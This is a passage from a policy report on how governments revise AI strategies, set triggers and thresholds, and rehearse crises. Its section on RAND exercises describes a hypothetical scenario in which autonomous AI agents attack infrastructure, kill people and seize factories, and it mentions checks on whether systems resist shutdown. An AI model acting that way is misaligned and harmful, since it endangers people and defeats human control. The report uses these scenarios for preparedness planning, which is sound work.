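Ministers also wanted to depend less on foreign platforms, which could be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Eight days later, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The strategy doesn't list the services that such an order would stop or include a plan for replacing them. To reduce this dependence, it relies mainly on Canadian-controlled computing power, including 850 megawatts that companies have proposed to provide by 2030.

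The targets are precise, but officials could not easily use them as warnings that the strategy was falling behind. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. That requires a gain of more than 5 points a year, about twice the rise that businesses were planning for the following year. At a steady pace, the figure should reach 28 percent by mid-2028, but the strategy has no such checkpoint, so a government that was far behind then would not have to change anything.

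The government also expects productivity gains to add 3 percent to GDP, which it values at nearly C$200 billion. Canada's GDP is a little over C$3 trillion, so 3 percent is about C$100 billion a year. The larger figure may be a total over several years, but the strategy does not explain it.

The strategy also has no scenarios. The government projects 250,000 new AI-related jobs by 2031 but has no plan for a future in which AI removes more jobs than it creates. An opposition politician told Global News that the country had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. Statistics Canada will track AI's effects on the labor market "to guide policy". This provides two of the seven parts of a trigger (an indicator and a body to measure it) but no threshold or action. The government promises to review and update the strategy but gives no date.

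Canada's AI strategy leaves legislation for later. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, criticizes the government for putting off the hard choices and planning no AI-specific regulation, relying instead on updated privacy rules. Taylor Owen, a member of the task force that advised the government, also wanted the protections in the strategy itself, according to Rieger (2026), in *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*. The strategy came out about five months late. The government ran a 30-day consultation in October 2025 and meant to publish by the end of that year, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026).

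The strategy relies on federal departments to buy from Canadian AI companies, and an earlier plan of this kind failed. The Logic reports that the government gutted its previous program for buying from innovative companies in February 2024, after departments repeatedly spent less than they were required to. A rule that returned unspent money each year would have exposed the problem sooner.

### Britain

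Britain's new government cut planned AI spending in 2024 and partly reversed the cut the next year. Labour won the July 2024 election, and in August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the previous government, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It blamed the public finances. In January 2025 it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which has 50 actions meant to speed up growth, and in June it promised £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

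The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published a year after the plan, lists 38 of the 50 actions as met. This is the government's own assessment, and most of what it counts is activity. For example, the government wants to train 10 million workers by 2030 and reports that it and its partners have delivered more than a million AI courses, but one worker can take several courses. A better measure in the same report is the share of the health service's chest X-rays that AI assists with, now a third, because it shows how widely staff use the tool.

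The largest new item is the Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise. It can spend up to £500 million on British AI companies, or less if good companies don't appear. In its first year the unit gave researchers and start-ups computing time and put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery, so it has not been trying to build a national rival to OpenAI. The progress report has no rule for when the unit should stop supporting a company that falls behind.

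Britain's AI Growth Zones put much less public money at risk. The government chose five areas where data centers get faster planning decisions and grid connections, and in some cases cheaper power. It gives each zone £5 million to encourage local use of AI, and attributes £28.2 billion in investment to the zones. If companies lose interest, the state would lose little money directly, though it may have reserved grid capacity that others wanted.

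Britain gets unusually good information about AI from the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and has tested 30 frontier models. But the progress report does not link the institute's findings to any action elsewhere in the plan, and it does not use the scenarios that the government's science office published nine months earlier. The closest thing to a trigger for action is a new unit on AI and the future of work, which will advise ministers on when to introduce new policies. The unit could do this much better if ministers agreed on thresholds beforehand.

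### Singapore, South Korea and Australia

Singapore replaced its 2019 AI strategy in December 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had changed what people expected of AI, and a few months later promised more than S$1 billion over five years. Since then it has mostly added guidance. Schwab and colleagues list a 2026 kit for testing applications built on language models and guidelines on securing AI systems. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary. Officials can update a testing guide within months as models change, but companies can ignore it. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI recommends reporting serious incidents above a threshold of importance but doesn't define the threshold.

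South Korea went further in both legislation and spending, although the ministry in charge of its AI Basic Act promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. President Lee Jae-myung won a snap election in June 2025 after promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. He then proposed 10.1 trillion won of AI spending for 2026, about three times the 2025 amount.

South Korea has attached a stopping rule to part of its AI funding, but the rule applies to individual teams and not to the whole program. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, general models that others can adapt, and said it would drop teams at regular reviews. The goal is at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, including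 one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Few governments would find it easy to drop a national champion. But the ministry immediately said it would pick another team, and it has no published rule for ending the contest if even the best team falls far behind.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but it later dropped the plan. The Productivity Commission, its economic adviser, had urged it to pause the guardrails. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws instead and provides A$29.9 million for a new safety institute, which is meant to advise on gaps in those laws but has no enforcement powers.

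Some of Australia's most specific AI rules come from New South Wales. Schwab and colleagues found that the state accounts for 13 of the country's 25 provisions on testing AI, and its agencies must use an assessment that covers whether a system can be shut down without resisting.

### Kenya and Brazil

Kenya published its first national AI strategy in March 2025. The strategy promises a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the government has not yet set up. A bill that reached the Senate in February 2026 would create an AI commissioner, have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and make developers assess their models' risks. So far Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI.

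Brazil's main AI bill has been before its Congress for more than three years. Meanwhile, the government announced a plan to spend R$23 billion on AI between 2024 and 2028, and other bodies used their existing powers to write rules. The council that governs Brazil's courts issued a resolution in 2025 requiring courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only three reporting duties with both a deadline and a penalty, including this one. The electoral court issued rules on AI-generated campaign material in 2026, in time for the October elections.

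A government with a slow parliament could copy this. The invented country's health ministry already supervises hospitals, so it could require them to report AI failures within three days without waiting for an AI law.

### The EU postponement

Among everyday uses of AI, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems in the most detail. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses students, judges creditworthiness or helps the police. Companies must manage the risks, keep records, allow human oversight and check the system before selling it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

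On July 24, 2026, nine days before the first deadline, the EU published an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI inside products has until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. Those are delays of 16 and 12 months. The EU kept every duty already in force and added two bans that take effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes.

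Under the European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards and guidance they needed, or twelve months after for AI inside products. If that confirmation never came, the duties would have started on the two dates that are now law. Parliament and the member states removed the condition and kept the dates.

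#### The case that it was a sensible correction

Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025 but ran late. Without them, each company has to guess what testing is good enough, pay lawyers to defend the guess, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appears, which would hurt small companies most.

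The Act also risked coming too early. Before the postponement, Özcan and her co-authors warned in the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* that the Act could lock institutions into rules that don't match how AI develops, and they expected it to be difficult to amend. The EU took three years to pass the Act but eight months to change it, which suggests it can correct a mistake when a deadline forces it to.

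#### The case that it was under-reaction

The same authors also argued that rules which take years cannot govern technology that changes in months. If the whole industry were improving at METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the 16-month delay would bring about as much progress as 30 months at the old pace. Employers and banks will adopt much more capable systems during the delay, and a rejected job applicant will have fewer rights than the Act promised. The delay responds to a problem in the standards bodies, not to any finding that these uses have become safer.

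Schwab and colleagues note that the amendment also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on the whole industry. The EU's most detailed safety rules for the most capable models therefore bind only the companies that signed them.

Lobbying may explain the delay as well as the late standards do. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. In the meantime, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it disliked.

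#### Fixed dates and conditions

The two sides mainly disagree about how much harm the duties would prevent without standards. Suppose, for illustration, that starting on time would cost companies an extra €1 billion in work they later had to redo, and that with standards the duties would prevent €1.5 billion of harm a year, or €2 billion over 16 months. Starting on time would then be better if the duties were more than half as effective without standards as with them.

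That share probably varies by duty. A company doesn't need a European standard to keep logs or put a person in charge of a system. Testing a hiring tool for bias is much harder without an agreed method. The EU could have started the simple duties on time and postponed the rest. It could also have followed South Korea, where companies had to start complying on the original date but faced no fines in the first year.

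The Commission's condition would have changed little. The duties for stand-alone systems could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the standards ready before June 2027, and the standards were already late. Companies would also have had to plan for a date that one institution could choose with only six months' notice. Parliament and the member states were probably right to prefer a fixed date.

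Neither design included a condition based on harm, though. If complaints about AI hiring tools tripled next spring, the EU could not bring the duties forward without passing another law.

Moving a deadline at the last minute also makes the next one harder to believe. Garrigues, a law firm, called the publication "very last minute". A company that had paid to be ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over a competitor that had ignored the deadline, so both have less reason to prepare for the 2027 date.

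Postponing the duties that depended on the late standards was reasonable, but the other duties didn't need to wait. The invented country could avoid this mistake when setting rules for AI note-taking tools in its hospitals. From January 2028, whatever happened, hospitals would have to tell patients about the tools and keep logs. They would have to start testing the tools six months after the health agency published a test, and by January 2029 at the latest. If the agency recorded more than a set number of harmful errors in a quarter, hospitals would have to start testing immediately with whatever method the agency had.

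### The answers side by side

| Government | What changed | What set it off | Money | Threshold that starts a duty or action | Review date, or way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | New strategy (June 2026); more for adoption, less for computing; no AI law planned | New government; reliance on foreign suppliers; few businesses using AI | C$2.36 billion | None | Review promised, no date |
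| Britain | Growth plan with 50 actions (January 2025); Sovereign AI Unit | New government; weak growth | £2 billion for computing; up to £500 million for the unit | None; a unit will advise on when to act on jobs | Report after one year; no stopping rule |
| EU | High-risk duties postponed (July 2026); two bans added | Late standards; pressure from companies | None | Computing power used in training, for general-purpose models only | New fixed dates |
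| Singapore | New strategy (December 2023), then voluntary guides | Arrival of capable chatbots | More than S$1 billion over five years | None | — |
| South Korea | AI law in force (January 2026); contest to build national models | New president; wish to match leading countries | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 | Computing power, with two further conditions | Contest drops weaker teams |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails dropped (December 2025) | Worry about productivity | A$29.9 million for a safety institute | None | Institute advises on gaps in the law |
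| Kenya | First strategy (March 2025); bill (February 2026) | No earlier strategy existed | — | None in force | Strategy ends in 2030 |
| Brazil | Spending plan (2024); rules for courts (2025) and campaigns (2026) | Stalled bill; October 2026 elections | R$23 billion, 2024 to 2028 | None | Plan ends in 2028 |

A dash means that no reliable answer is available. It does not mean that the government spent nothing or never reviews its plan.

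### The pattern in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied rules rather than spending. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI and divided them into 382 provisions. They also recorded 205 cases where they looked for a rule and found none. An AI model proposed the coding for about four in five of the provisions and cases combined, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

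Ten of the twenty governments in the study have no binding rule of their own on general-purpose AI. Of the 85 binding provisions, the EU has 26 and Brazil 18, together more than half. Britain has produced 16 documents, more than any other country in the study, but none of its 12 binding provisions puts a duty on a company that builds models. The number of documents a government publishes is therefore a poor guide to what it can legally require.

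According to the study's summary, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's act as such a requirement. The detailed findings are more likely to be right, which would make South Korea the only country in the study to have written such a requirement itself.

Like most of the twenty, Canada and Britain have no triggers. Only the EU and South Korea have duties that depend on a property of the model. None of the twenty has a prohibition that takes effect at a stated level of ability. Most rules that require safety tests don't define what counts as passing.

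Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI has the closest thing to a working trigger that a buyer of AI could copy. Suppliers must have a system checked before its release and again after any major update to the model. The invented country could put the same clause in its hospital contracts, and it would work however fast AI progresses, because each new model would have to be checked.

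The most demanding proposals come mainly from countries with smaller AI industries. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts said they expected their country's bill not to advance in its current form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 before adopting it.

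### What sets off a revision

Elections explain the timing of several changes better than any event in AI does. New governments came in shortly before the revisions in Britain, Canada and South Korea, and before Chile's bill stalled. This is limited evidence, because a country that votes every four years has an election in about half of all two-year periods. Britain's reversal over a supercomputer in Edinburgh is stronger evidence, because the same ministers cancelled one supercomputer and funded another within a year, citing money and growth both times.

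Governments also copy each other. Canada's government justifies its plan to buy shares in AI companies by pointing to France, Japan and the United States, and compares its businesses' use of AI with that of Germany and the Nordic countries. Britain wants to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Such comparisons can be useful evidence of what is possible, but a government that tries to match other countries' targets will also repeat their mistakes. The metaverse and hydrogen plans spread from country to country in much the same way.

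Trade pressure seems to affect the direction of a revision more than its timing. Canada's strategy, written when relations with Washington were poor, refers often to sovereignty, new partners and foreign control. American threats and European companies' complaints pushed the EU in the same direction, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Evidence about AI influences government strategies most when it concerns use. Canada's adoption figures plainly shaped its spending, while evidence about what AI can do had much less influence. Canada set targets for 2031 and 2034 without estimating what AI will be able to do in those years, and only C$50 million of the new C$2.36 billion, about 2 percent, goes to the institute that would measure AI's abilities.

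Evidence about AI capabilities has had more effect on the guidance that supervisors write for organizations they already oversee. British financial regulators issued a joint statement in 2026 on frontier AI and resistance to cyberattacks. India's cyber agency added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organizations must report within six hours. Across the whole study, four documents by financial supervisors contain a quarter of the guidance provisions that a regulator could enforce. Supervisors can change their guidance without a vote in parliament, and a bank that ignores it may have to explain itself at the next inspection.

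For the invented country, this suggests putting triggers that need frequent changes into supervisors' guidance, and using the national strategy for money, legal powers and review dates. But supervisors reach only the organizations they already supervise. A bookkeeping firm with foreign clients, for example, may have no supervisor.

### What the documents cannot show

Ministers choose which reasons to publish, so the published reasons for a change may not be the real ones. A finance minister who delayed a law to avoid a tariff would probably describe the delay as simplification. Comparing dates can suggest a cause, as with the company letter and the EU's change of position, but it can't prove one.

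The documents also don't show what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. Canadian departments, by contrast, failed to spend money they were obliged to spend.

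Decisions not to revise a strategy leave almost no record. A government that considered the June cut-off and kept its plan because it judged the plan still sound would not appear in any comparison of revisions, even if that was the right decision.

Some triggers may be secret. Schwab and colleagues left out defense and national security because governments often don't publish those rules, and a cyber agency may well have classified plans for losing access to American models. Secrecy makes sense for some triggers. The invented country has good reason to hide the point at which it would stop exporting valves, but it should publish its trigger for retraining places so that workers and colleges can rely on it.

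## Who runs the plan, and how to rehearse and check it

A trigger, published or secret, has no effect until somebody acts on it. Four jobs each need a named person and a deputy: watching the indicators, declaring that one has passed its threshold, releasing the money, and ending the action when the country no longer needs it.

One office should not hold all four jobs. A finance minister who also declares thresholds passed can save money by not declaring them, and a manager who decides when her own program ends has a reason to keep it going. Splitting the jobs adds handovers, though, and each takes time. The Welsh lockdown of October 2020 began 18 days after the advice to tighten restrictions.

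The invented country could therefore give each job a deadline. Once the cyber agency reports a result, the declaring official has five working days to decide. If she does nothing, the law treats the threshold as crossed. She can refuse, but she must give her reasons in writing to a parliamentary committee, which can keep them secret.

### Where to put the jobs

A science office is good at describing futures because it has no policy of its own to defend. Britain's is the best-known example, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes its latest set as material for other departments to use. But the office took almost three years to replace its first scenarios, which is too slow for monitoring indicators, and it controls no money.

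A security institute can measure what models do. *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap*, by Csernatoni and Pawlak, describes the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated break-in, but it struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. Testers are the right people to report such results, but they are less suited to deciding what a country should spend in response, partly because they depend on developers for early access and may not want to upset them.

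Finance ministries control the money and already watch for financial shocks, so they can act quickly on a warning. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned finance ministers about both a disorderly fall in markets and the risks of frontier AI (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). But finance ministries also have the strongest reason to decide that a threshold has not quite been reached.

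A cabinet unit, which serves the prime minister, can call every ministry to a meeting. Canada's Privy Council Office has done some of this work. Its intelligence analysts warned in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that unexpected leaps in capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise", and two years later the office co-hosted the scenario workshop described earlier. But such a unit focuses on whatever has the prime minister's attention, which may not be AI when an indicator moves.

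The invented country could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who does it | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Cyber agency, tax office, state IT agency and testing unit, each for its own indicator | Report within 2 working days | They already collect the data |
| Declaring | Head of a small cabinet unit | 5 working days, then automatic | Neither runs the tests nor pays for the action |
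| Releasing money | Finance ministry | 2 working days | Checks the paperwork but cannot refuse |
| Ending | Cabinet unit, after hearing from the ministry that runs the action | 1 month after the condition for standing down is met | Has no staff in the program |

The first three deadlines add up to nine working days, which is too long for the hospital program because it has no time to spare under the British institute's shortest estimate. The cyber agency should send a provisional result halfway through its month of testing, so that the paperwork is finished when the final result arrives. The trigger for losing access to a model needs none of these steps.

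### Sharing the monitoring

Ten governments already cooperate on testing through a network of public testing bodies, set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation, and it completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

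Its members have also tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise that checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another, in July 2025, on AI agents that leak sensitive information, commit fraud or attack computers. Australia took part before it had announced a safety institute, by borrowing researchers from its national science agency, a university and several small organizations. A country of 10 million people could also take part this way.

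Regional bodies can take on more of the work. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cyberattack tests in the July 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). An EU member with no testing staff benefits from those tests. The invented country might have to build a smaller version of the office with its neighbors.

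Countries have a strong statistical reason to pool their tests. Suppose the cyber trigger fires when a model breaks into the simulated network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 15 percent will reach that threshold by luck 18 percent of the time. If five countries each make ten attempts and pool the results, the equivalent threshold is 15 of 50, which the same model will reach about 0.5 percent of the time.

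If a country relies entirely on tests run abroad, nobody will test models on its hospital software, and perhaps not in its language. It also has to accept the priorities of the government that pays for the tests. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the commerce secretary gave the American body that founded the network new instructions in June 2025, centered on the security of AI systems. A country that had been counting on that body to study bias in benefit decisions, for example, would have had no say in the change.

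The network's published work is also mostly about how to test, so a ministry that wants to know whether a particular model passed a threshold last week still has to run the test or get the result from someone who did.

A small country with one health service and one cyber agency could offer its record of attacks on its hospitals in return for early test results. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the biggest gap in governing AI-assisted attacks is evidence of actual misuse, because each group of defenders sees only part of an attack. Such a country can keep an unusually complete record.

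### What officials could not decide in American exercises

RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts how RAND developed a crisis exercise called "The Day After" for studies of nuclear proliferation and later used it for attacks on information systems. RAND now uses a version for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, although experts disagree about the definition. Ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation, play the American president's senior security advisers for two hours. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they recommend a response. The crisis then changes, and they recommend another.

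Girven, who works on these exercises, says RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, when it published its first report on the exercises. RAND now reports having run hundreds of simulations, some with international partners (RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*).

The most detailed account is *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and have begun taking over factories.

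All four groups got stuck on who was behind the attack. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and ask for its help at the same time. They also did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only those, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. The two groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

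Based on this, Smith and colleagues recommended three main preparations: building the ability to analyze AI systems and attacks quickly, strengthening critical infrastructure with backups and secure communications, and writing a response plan before a crisis.

Other scenarios produced different arguments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them, and their top request was better early warning of outbreaks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six exercises, in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year and an American company says it has already done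 so. Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true and how long they had to act. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead wanted faster and more aggressive measures than the government's usual procedures could deliver.

The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Of the 50 participants in the four rogue-AI exercises, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, and only one group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Players had two hours and no preparation, so the exercises mostly show their first reactions. They also show which capabilities players wished they had, but not whether those capabilities would have helped. To test that, Smith and colleagues suggest running the same crisis again with players who have the missing capabilities.

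### What transfers to a small country

The exercises simulate the American government, which can order American companies to act, use military force and bargain with China as an equal. A small country can do none of these things. Who attacked matters less to a small country, because most of its possible responses would be the same in any case. RAND's players identified a few such measures, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

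The invented country would have almost the same practical gaps. Its health minister would also need a list of systems to disconnect, a way to talk to hospitals if the telephone network failed, and someone who could tell whether a company's claim about its model was true. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives an economic reason to invest in these preparations. If AI accidents become common, a country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could end up better off than one that adopted it first.

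Three European governments have rehearsed a problem closer to the invented country's. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses whatever influence it had through the developer.

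The officials argued about whether they faced a national crisis or a cybercrime problem for the police, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They could judge FlowGPT's risks only from the developer's own assessment, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Afterwards, their priorities included agreed thresholds, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and independent testing. They also thought that specific advice to the organizations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning.

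This is the best direct evidence that officials without thresholds lose time in an AI crisis, though it comes from one scenario and roughly fifty people. The second half fits the invented country better than the first half does, because that country has no developer to turn against. Shamir and colleagues based the scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which any government can use for free.

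Few other examples are public. The think tank ISIS Malaysia ran a cyber crisis exercise with the country's security sector (*Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector*, 2026). In October 2026 Japan's finance minister said the G7 would rehearse AI-driven attacks on the financial system (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026), but officials have set no date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). The part of the G7's official statement quoted in Radiocor's *G7* mentions only a discussion of how to strengthen collective preparedness. Sweden's financial supervisor has begun examining how banks and insurers protect themselves, which may be more useful to Swedish customers this year than the G7 exercise.

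The invented country could borrow RAND's two-hour format and add real actions. The cyber agency sends the cabinet unit a test result marked "exercise". The unit's deputy handles it because the head is on vacation. The finance ministry moves $1,000 from the reserve to a hospital's account, and the hospital runs its notes on the substitute model for an hour. An observer records how long each step took and who did not answer the phone. In a second round, the alarm turns out to be false and officials have to end the action, which they will have practiced less than starting it.

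### How often to review the plan

Offices will read some indicators every two months and others every few minutes, but they can review the plan less often. Officials could do a full review every six months, rewriting scenarios, reconsidering thresholds and checking the funding. One of the two reviews each year could fall a few months before the budget.

Reviewing the plan every six months is a compromise between keeping up with AI and leaving officials time for other work. At METR's central estimate for Anthropic, six months brings about as much progress as eleven months did at the old pace, so a yearly review would have to cover nearly two years' worth. RAND sets its crisis scenarios only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI changes so fast, and a plan reviewed yearly might be revised only once before such a crisis. Quarterly reviews would take up much of the officials' time. If each review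 takes two officials five weeks, four would take 20 weeks of their year.

Some changes cannot wait for the next scheduled review, so the cabinet unit should call an early one when at least two of the four kinds of indicator (capability, access, price and labor market) pass a warning level in the same quarter. Suppose each kind passes its level by chance in one quarter out of ten, independently of the others. If one were enough to trigger a review, about a third of quarters would bring an unnecessary one. Requiring two reduces that to about 5 percent of quarters, or about once in five years. Losing access to a major model should be enough on its own, since that is an event and not a noisy measurement.

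An early review must not delay a trigger that has already fired. Increases to a threshold should take effect three months after the review that approves them, so that officials cannot raise a threshold just before a model passes it. Decreases can apply at once.

### How such plans die

Plans like this rarely end with an announcement. An outsider can still notice when one has stopped working:

- **Nobody uses the scenarios.** Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the federal government's own foresight office, offered four scenarios in February 2026 to help policymakers question their assumptions. The national AI strategy that followed in June contains none. The visible sign is a year of budget requests that each give results for only one future.
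- **The triggers lose their money.** A reserve is tempting in a bad year, and a finance ministry can borrow from it without touching the trigger itself. The cyber and job triggers need $260 million between them, so if the balance in the public accounts falls below that, the government can no longer keep both promises.
- **Someone moves a threshold quietly.** Changing one can be right, as when Congress openly altered the comparison in its unemployment law in 2010. The warning sign is a figure that differs from last year's with no date, reason or signature beside it.
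- **One forecast becomes the official view again.** A budget needs a single number for tax revenue, so economists choose one, and other ministries copy it into their own plans. The sign is the same AI growth figure in several documents with no range. The finance ministry can prevent this by printing a second number next to the first, such as the $875 million less in taxes that it would collect if foreign clients replaced a quarter of the country's exposed office workers.

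### Ten questions for an auditor or parliament

It is easy to answer yes to questions about a plan. An auditor should ask for a document or a demonstration each time.

1. For each foreign AI service the country relies on, how quickly could it disappear, and when did staff last test the replacement?
2. Which spending decision in the past year changed because of a scenario, and how did the chosen policy do in the scenario where it performed worst?
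3. Does every trigger have all seven parts, including the money and a condition for standing down?
4. Will each action finish before the harm is likely to arrive, even if the work takes half as long again as planned?
5. Who declares that a threshold has been passed, who is the deputy, and what happens if neither of them decides?
6. Is the money in the reserve today, and can the finance ministry release it without a new vote?
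7. Who can end each action, and does that person also run it?
8. If the foreign institute that supplies a test result stopped publishing tomorrow, who would measure instead?
9. When did officials last rehearse, how long did the slowest step take, and what did they change afterwards?
10. Which thresholds and official forecasts have changed since the last review, who approved the changes, and why?
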